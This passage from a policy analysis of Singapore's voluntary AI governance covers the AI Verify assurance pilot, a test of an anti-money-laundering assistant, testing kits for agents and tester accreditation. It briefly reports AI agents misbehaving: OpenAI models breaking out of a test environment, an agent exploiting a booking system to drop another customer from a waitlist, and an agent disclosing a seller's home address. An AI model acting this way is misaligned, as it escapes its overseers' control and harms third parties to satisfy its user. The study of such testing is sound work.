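MPs from both the governing party and the opposition have pressed the government on this. In February 2026, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot Grok, Cai Yinzhou asked how MDDI would audit AI models for compliance with its governance framework. MDDI (2026) replied that testing standards were "still developing", pointed to AI Verify as practical support, and said it would update its policies as standards matured. It did not mention audits. In August, Cai asked whether MDDI would move from voluntary to mandatory requirements where the consequences of failure were serious, and MDDI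 referred him to an answer it had given another MP in July.

MLex reporter James Konstantin Galvez raised a similar doubt about Wong's approach to privacy and AI. Galvez wrote that other governments might find AI-specific legislation or stronger enforcement powers more practical, partly because few regulators have the expertise to work so closely with companies.

Wong responds mainly by pointing to incentives and the burden on small companies. She told Foo that adoption by businesses was "the key thing that we want to achieve", beyond what is on paper or in rules and regulations. In July 2026 she told DPEX Network that companies that design for trust from the start have an advantage over competitors and can move faster. She compared this to designing a car around its passengers. She also said guidance should not be too prescriptive because small companies have fewer people to think about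 these issues.

This is a good answer for companies that want to test but don't know how or can't afford to. There are probably many of them, and a legal duty alone would not teach them how to test. But it gives little reason to test to a company that sees no profit in it. Wong also said, correctly, that building in trust makes companies more resilient to changes in regulation, but this will only persuade companies that expect such changes. A government that keeps saying it has no plans for a general AI law weakens that incentive.

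Singapore's privacy law, which Wong works on in her other job, gives some idea of what a legal duty can do. It requires organisations to appoint a data protection officer, and over 190,000 had registered one, according to DPEX Network. The foundation had a little over 200 member companies in 2025. The comparison is unfair in some ways, since naming an officer is far easier than testing an AI system, and companies can use the foundation's free tools without joining. Even so, voluntary encouragement seems very unlikely to reach anywhere near 190,000 organisations.

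The privacy regulator also runs a sandbox in which companies check technical designs before release. Wong told MLex that her staff discuss engineering details, such as whether to add a "salt", a random value that makes scrambled data harder to reverse. Companies in the sandbox are working to meet a legal requirement, and they risk enforcement if they ignore the regulator's advice. No such requirement applies to the foundation's AI tests, so a developer who disagrees with a result can end the discussion.

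Liability could give companies some of the incentive to test that they now lack, without a law making testing compulsory. IMDA gathered legal experts to consider whether private law, which governs claims between people and companies, can deal with harm caused by AI agents. Wong said the resulting discussion paper raised many questions that still needed answers. If courts came to treat a recognised test as part of reasonable care, a company that skipped it would take a financial risk. But a rule based on reasonable care would leave some victims without compensation, because even careful companies can cause harm. One MP asked about strict liability, under which a company pays whether or not it was at fault. MDDI accepted that risks "may persist despite reasonable safeguards" and pointed to its voluntary framework and existing laws on online harm.

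### The position on legislation by late 2026

Singapore had no general AI law as of November 2026, so the policy Lee described in 2023 was still in place. The government had become more specific about when it might regulate. Its *NAIS update*, a 2026 revision of the national AI strategy, made "stronger societal assurance" a priority. The MP Alex Yeo quoted the update's promise to "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective" and asked what thresholds would apply.

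MDDI (2026) answered on 7 July that the need for regulation depended on how a technology was used, what harm it might cause, and whether existing measures dealt with that harm effectively. It added that guidelines for particular sectors might not require compliance at first, but would give regulators useful feedback for future policy. This is the closest the government has come to explaining how voluntary practice could turn into law. But MDDI listed factors without setting thresholds, so an MP could not use the answer to show that a law was due.

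To find out whether voluntary measures work, the government also needs to know what happens at companies that ignore them, and those companies are the least likely to send it feedback. The foundation could collect hundreds of good test reports and still know very little about the worst systems in use.

The official wording on AI agents has barely changed. In October 2025, MDDI (2025) said it was reviewing how to strengthen its frameworks for more autonomous systems and running trials to learn how to use them responsibly. Senior Minister of State Tan Kiat How told Parliament much the same a year later, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026). Between these statements, the government published a framework under which companies should not let agents take high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review. MDDI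 described the framework as guidance, even for agents that deal with the public.

Singapore is developing or considering more technical controls for AI agents. In November 2026, Tin, who had asked about a regulator in 2023, proposed a national registry that would let people verify an agent's identity and what it is allowed to do. AsiaOne reported that Jasmin Lau, replying for the government, supported the aim and said the government would assess whether a registry might eventually be needed. The central bank is developing a system that checks an agent's authority before the agent carries out a financial transaction, and keeps records for auditors. IMDA is exploring with Google, Cloudflare and others whether the internet's domain name system could be used to identify agents. Unlike tests before release, such checks could stop an unauthorised payment as it happens, but an agent with valid credentials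 can still make a bad decision.

Lau also said that Singapore would use its 2027 chairmanship of ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian countries, to promote international standards and common tools for testing agents. Singapore cannot require its neighbours to adopt them. Asked in July whether Singapore would push its approach to data on other members, Wong said, "We do not enact approaches for ASEAN."

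## Shameek Kundu and the testing of real applications

Wong and Lee want experience with testing before they write general rules, and much of that experience came from the foundation's work while Kundu was its executive director. Until then, most AI testing had examined language models on their own. Under Kundu, the foundation began testing applications, the finished products that a bank or hospital makes by connecting a model to its own data, instructions and software.

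The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) gives two reasons for this. A made-up answer that an office helpdesk can tolerate may be dangerous in a hospital, so a tester has to know where people will use the system. An application also has more parts than a model and can fail in more places, for example by fetching the wrong document before the model answers. At an event on 30 May 2025, the foundation described the aim as making AI reliable enough for wide adoption, or even "boring and predictable".

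Some evidence suggests that the surrounding system matters this much. The testing firm Resaro (2025) found that the same model could pass or fail tests for hallucination, meaning invented statements, depending on the subject and how a system prompted it. Resaro sells application tests, so it has a reason to stress this. But Singapore's AI Safety Institute also warns, in *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, that a model with excellent benchmark scores may fail once a company adds its own data and filters.

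The foundation called work on model safety necessary but not sufficient, which seems right. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in 2026, they were still with the developer, so no bank or hospital could have prevented the breakout by testing its own application.

### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

The foundation and IMDA launched the pilot in February 2025 to collect good practice from people who were already testing AI. Seventeen organisations with generative AI applications from ten industries worked with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places, including the US, Britain, France and Taiwan.

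Each application had to be live or intended to go live, and its tester had to be a firm that had neither built nor deployed it. Nine of the 17 were fully in production, seven were in beta or open to a limited group, and one was still in testing. Twelve were for an organisation's own staff, and twelve kept a person in the loop. Most summarised text or searched a company's documents for answers, and only three used a model to direct an agent.

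Deployers first decided which risks mattered to them. They chose inaccuracy most often, for 15 applications, followed by breaches of the rules for a particular use and unsafe content, for nine each. The testers then needed something they could measure.

| Application | Tester | Risk | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIND Interview's tool for screening job candidates | Fairly | Unfair bias | Impact ratios, which compare how often the tool favours each group, by sex and race |
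| Standard Chartered's drafter of emails to wealthy clients | PwC | Inaccurate or inconsistent drafts | Rate of invented or contradictory statements; similarity of drafts made from the same inputs |
| Changi Airport's chatbot for travellers | Guardrails AI and PRISM Eval | Refusing reasonable requests | Share of refused requests that the chatbot should have answered |
| Synapxe's health chatbot | AIDX | Unsafe content | Point scale for how well it blocked requests outside its policy |

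Participants most often had difficulty finding suitable test data, which they reported for 13 of the 17 applications. Testers used standard benchmarks for only five, mainly to check for general problems such as toxic content, because no public benchmark covers a company's internal documents. They wrote test questions for the particular application in nine cases, simulated unusual situations in ten, and attacked the system in seven. For a Malaysian customer-service chatbot, AIDX wrote attacks that played on local religious and racial sensitivities.

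Human reviewers and language models acting as judges then each scored the answers for 13 or 14 applications (the foundation's text and table differ by one). A judge model can score thousands of answers quickly, but it can be wrong. Leigh Bates of PwC UK warned in the foundation's report that a judge model might give higher scores to an application built on the same family of models as the judge, though PwC had not seen this happen.

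The foundation concluded that human experts were needed at every stage, from choosing the risks to interpreting the results. It gave the example of "faithfulness", a common measure that can mean either that the source supports everything in a summary or only that the source contradicts nothing in it. A summary with an invented detail fails by the first definition but may pass by the second. In another of its examples, a general score for summaries might give every fact equal weight, although a wrong number of polyps in a colonoscopy report could make the whole summary useless. A doctor would notice that, but the person who runs the software might not.

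Kundu said much the same when the findings came out in May 2025, calling the technology "not good enough for us to blindly trust", according to The Straits Times' *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*. He thought it might improve, but that testing still needed people for now. The foundation admitted that organisations underestimate how much of their experts' time this takes.

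The pilot also gave testers a reason to check an application's intermediate steps. Changi General Hospital used an application to summarise medical reports and recommend how often to check a patient. The testing firm Softserve compared the final recommendation with a human expert's answer, then added two checks. It compared the facts the model had extracted with the expert's list, and it ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guidelines to see which recommendation they led to. If the facts are right and the recommendation is wrong, the fault lies in the step from facts to recommendation. Ordinary Python scripts could do both extra checks, so the hospital depended less on a judge model.

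### What 17 volunteers can show

IMDA and the foundation deliberately did not ask for the test results. This probably made it easier to recruit companies, but it means the pilot's findings cover how to test applications, not how well they worked. The report doesn't show how many of the 17 applications had serious faults, or whether anyone withdrew a product.

The 17 deployers were also not a random sample. Their organisations were willing to let an outsider examine their software, and most had a person in the loop. The fact that 15 of them worried about accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how common that worry is in the economy as a whole.

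The tests were also small. Many took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and most testers ran a few hundred test cases. If an application fails at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* independent tests is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If an error occurs once in 1,000 requests, the chance of seeing it in 300 tests is only about 26%.

Finding rare errors takes far more test cases. Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of Guardrails AI, wrote in the foundation's report that about 10,000 prompts would catch a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. By the formula, 10,000 prompts have only about a 63% chance of catching such a failure, and reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000. Two testers, PRISM Eval and Verify AI, ran tens or hundreds of thousands of cases. But running many artificial prompts helps only if they resemble what users will ask.

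### A test of an anti-money-laundering assistant

Tookitaki, one of the companies in the pilot, sells software that alerts banks to possible money laundering. Its assistant, FinMate, writes a summary of each alert for the bank's investigator and has a chatbot that answers questions about the alert. AI Verify Foundation's *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025) describes how Resaro tested the summaries and the chatbot.

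Tookitaki worried that FinMate might get a name, an amount or a reason for suspicion wrong, which could lead an investigator to the wrong decision. It also worried that an employee might misuse the chatbot to see other customers' personal information, or ask it for tips on closing alerts automatically.

Resaro chose precision and recall to measure accuracy. Precision is the share of the facts in a summary that are correct, and recall is the share of the important facts that the summary includes. Suppose an alert has ten important facts, and FinMate's summary states eight facts, of which six are correct. Its precision is 6/8, or 75%, and its recall is 6/10, or 60%. Both matter because an invented warning sign could mislead an investigator, and an investigator who doesn't learn of a real one could close the case.

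Resaro made up alerts for which it knew the right answers and tested 400 summaries. Two hundred were in English, covering alerts with different numbers of people, and 100 were in Mandarin. For the other 100, Resaro deliberately added typing errors, negative ages and contradictory fields to the data. A language model extracted the facts from FinMate's answers, and simpler software compared them with the correct ones. Resaro also sent the chatbot 300 queries. To test for misuse, it collected requests that broke anti-money-laundering policies, varied them at random, and checked automatically whether the chatbot refused.

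The work took about 120 hours of Resaro's time and 30 of Tookitaki's. Direct costs were around S$290, partly because Hewlett Packard Enterprise provided its language-model service free. Even a small company could afford the computing at that price, but it might find 150 hours of skilled work harder to pay for.

The published case study contains no scores for precision, recall or refusals. Resaro wrote afterwards that its testing had helped to catch hallucinations and confirm that the controls on misuse were "airtight". "Airtight" is too strong, because even if all 300 queries had been attempts at misuse and the chatbot had refused every one, the true failure rate could still have been about 1%. Tookitaki's founder, Abhishek Chatterjee, said the work significantly improved the company's testing and made the product more resilient, but did not say what had changed.

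Resaro tested the whole FinMate application, but in Tookitaki's own test environment rather than at a bank, and without data from real clients. Real investigators might ask questions that neither company had thought of. Another company with a similar product could still copy the method and avoid some of the difficulties. For example, Resaro had to write special software to extract facts from the chatbot's answers because the answers had no consistent structure.

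### From the pilot to the Starter Kits

In May 2025, IMDA published the pilot's findings and a draft of its Starter Kit, a voluntary guide to testing applications built on language models. The draft covered the risks of hallucination, undesirable content, data leaks and attacks through prompts. More than 60 companies commented on it. The final version, IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), came out in January 2026, after Kundu had left, and added a fifth risk, bias in decisions. Testers can look for bias by comparing results across groups, or by changing one detail, such as an applicant's sex, and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

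The kit has three steps. A company identifies its risks and sets a pass mark for each, tests the application, and then decides whether the results are good enough. It tests the application's outputs first and then its components, especially if the outputs are poor, much as Softserve did at the hospital. Because a chatbot that refuses everything is safe but useless, the kit also includes tests for excessive caution.

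IMDA decided against a universal pass mark because a medical diagnosis tool needs to be more accurate than one for general customer enquiries. This is a good reason, but the decision, like AI Verify in 2022, leaves each company to set its own standard. Shared benchmarks would help customers compare results, but in January 2026 IMDA was still developing those for Singapore's law and general facts. It recommended none for bias or data leaks, because these depend too much on the application.

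In July 2025 the foundation and IMDA turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Under the rules in the foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the deployer and the tester keep the results between themselves unless one of them asks to share the results and the agency concerned agrees. Participants publish their methods and difficulties, but not their scores. The foundation was working towards paying part of the testers' fees, one condition being that the testing took place in Singapore.

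An application qualifies for the sandbox only if it would teach the foundation something new, for example because it uses agents or comes from a new industry. This makes the sandbox better for learning about testing but even less representative of ordinary applications. The sandbox had tested 30 applications by May 2026, according to The Edge Singapore.

### Testing agents

Kundu began working on agents before he left. At a foundation event with over 100 members, he gave an overview of ways to test agents, and Lee explained how such meetings informed government policy, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Agentic AI Systems in the Real World*. Anup Kumar of IBM told attendees that most of IBM's clients in the region were keen on agents that carry out several steps and use software tools, but were limiting the agents' autonomy for now.

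On 14 October 2026, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, announced a separate Starter Kit for AI agents. According to AsiaOne, he argued that giving AI more agency requires "greater assurance over how that agency is exercised". The kit has four steps: identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and the agent's logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. Monitoring, which was part of the last step in the earlier kit, is a separate step in this one.

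Ng gave the example of an agent in Australia whose user wanted a place in a gym class. Chee reported that the agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed somebody else from the waiting list. The agent could have received full marks on a test that only measured whether it completed its task, but a tester who read the log would have seen that it harmed another customer. In another of Ng's examples, Meta's Muse agent gave a buyer a seller's home address and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge. That agent may also have done what its user wanted while harming someone else.

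For this reason, the kit includes checks on whether an agent kept to its permissions and whether the safeguards worked. More than 20 companies that deploy or test AI contributed to the kit, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel. The method depends on good logs, however, and testers in the pilot had complained that four applications did not record enough of their intermediate steps. Testers also have to recognise harmful actions, which is harder when an agent does its task in a way nobody expected.

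### Accrediting the testers

The foundation said companies had trouble finding capable outside testers because there was no clear definition of a qualified one, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). When Teo announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026, she said it should set standards and maintain "a certain level of confidence in the testers themselves", The Edge Singapore reported.

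The foundation checks whether a firm can do the kinds of testing it offers, using guidelines such as the first Starter Kit. It also examines the firm's finances, capacity and track record, and asks for a commitment to do business in Singapore, according to its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*. That last condition is unrelated to skill and presumably reflects IMDA's other job of promoting local industry. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months.

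Ng named the first five accredited firms on 14 October: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Together they had tested nine of the 17 applications in the pilot, so the foundation had been able to watch them work. That is better evidence of competence than a form and a list of clients, but it also gave the five an advantage over firms the foundation did not know. Miguel Fernandes of Resaro had called for formal accreditation in the pilot report, and Resaro has a vote on the foundation's Governing Committee.

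Accreditation should help a buyer avoid a firm that cannot do what it advertises. Ng stressed that accreditation covers particular skills and does not mean a firm can test every kind of AI system. The foundation adds that accreditation does not guarantee the safety of any system a firm has tested, and that an assessment does not cover later changes to the application. The results may therefore no longer apply if a supplier updates the model inside an application a week after the test.

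It is less clear that accreditation makes results comparable. Some pilot participants wanted standards under which two testers would get the same result on the same system, but the published criteria do not require this. The foundation could check by planting known faults in an application, asking each firm to look for them without help, and comparing what they find. Missing most of the faults would cast doubt on a firm's accreditation.

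The safeguards for testers' independence are weaker. In the pilot, a tester counted as external if it had neither built nor deployed the application. That rules out the most obvious conflict of interest, but a tester may still depend on the deployer for its fee and for future work. The published criteria do not limit what else a tester may sell to the same client, or require it to report a bad result to anyone but the client. Checking a tester's finances may help a little, since a firm with many customers risks less by upsetting one of them.

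The testers also have ties to the foundation, which offers accredited firms introductions to potential customers and a part in developing testing standards. The firms can therefore influence the rules by which the foundation will judge them. Good standards would be hard to write without them, because the field is new and has few experts. The foundation could still publish how it handles these conflicts of interest and have people with no stake in the testing business make the decisions. The first five firms will have to apply for renewal in 2027, which would be a good time to add rules on independence.
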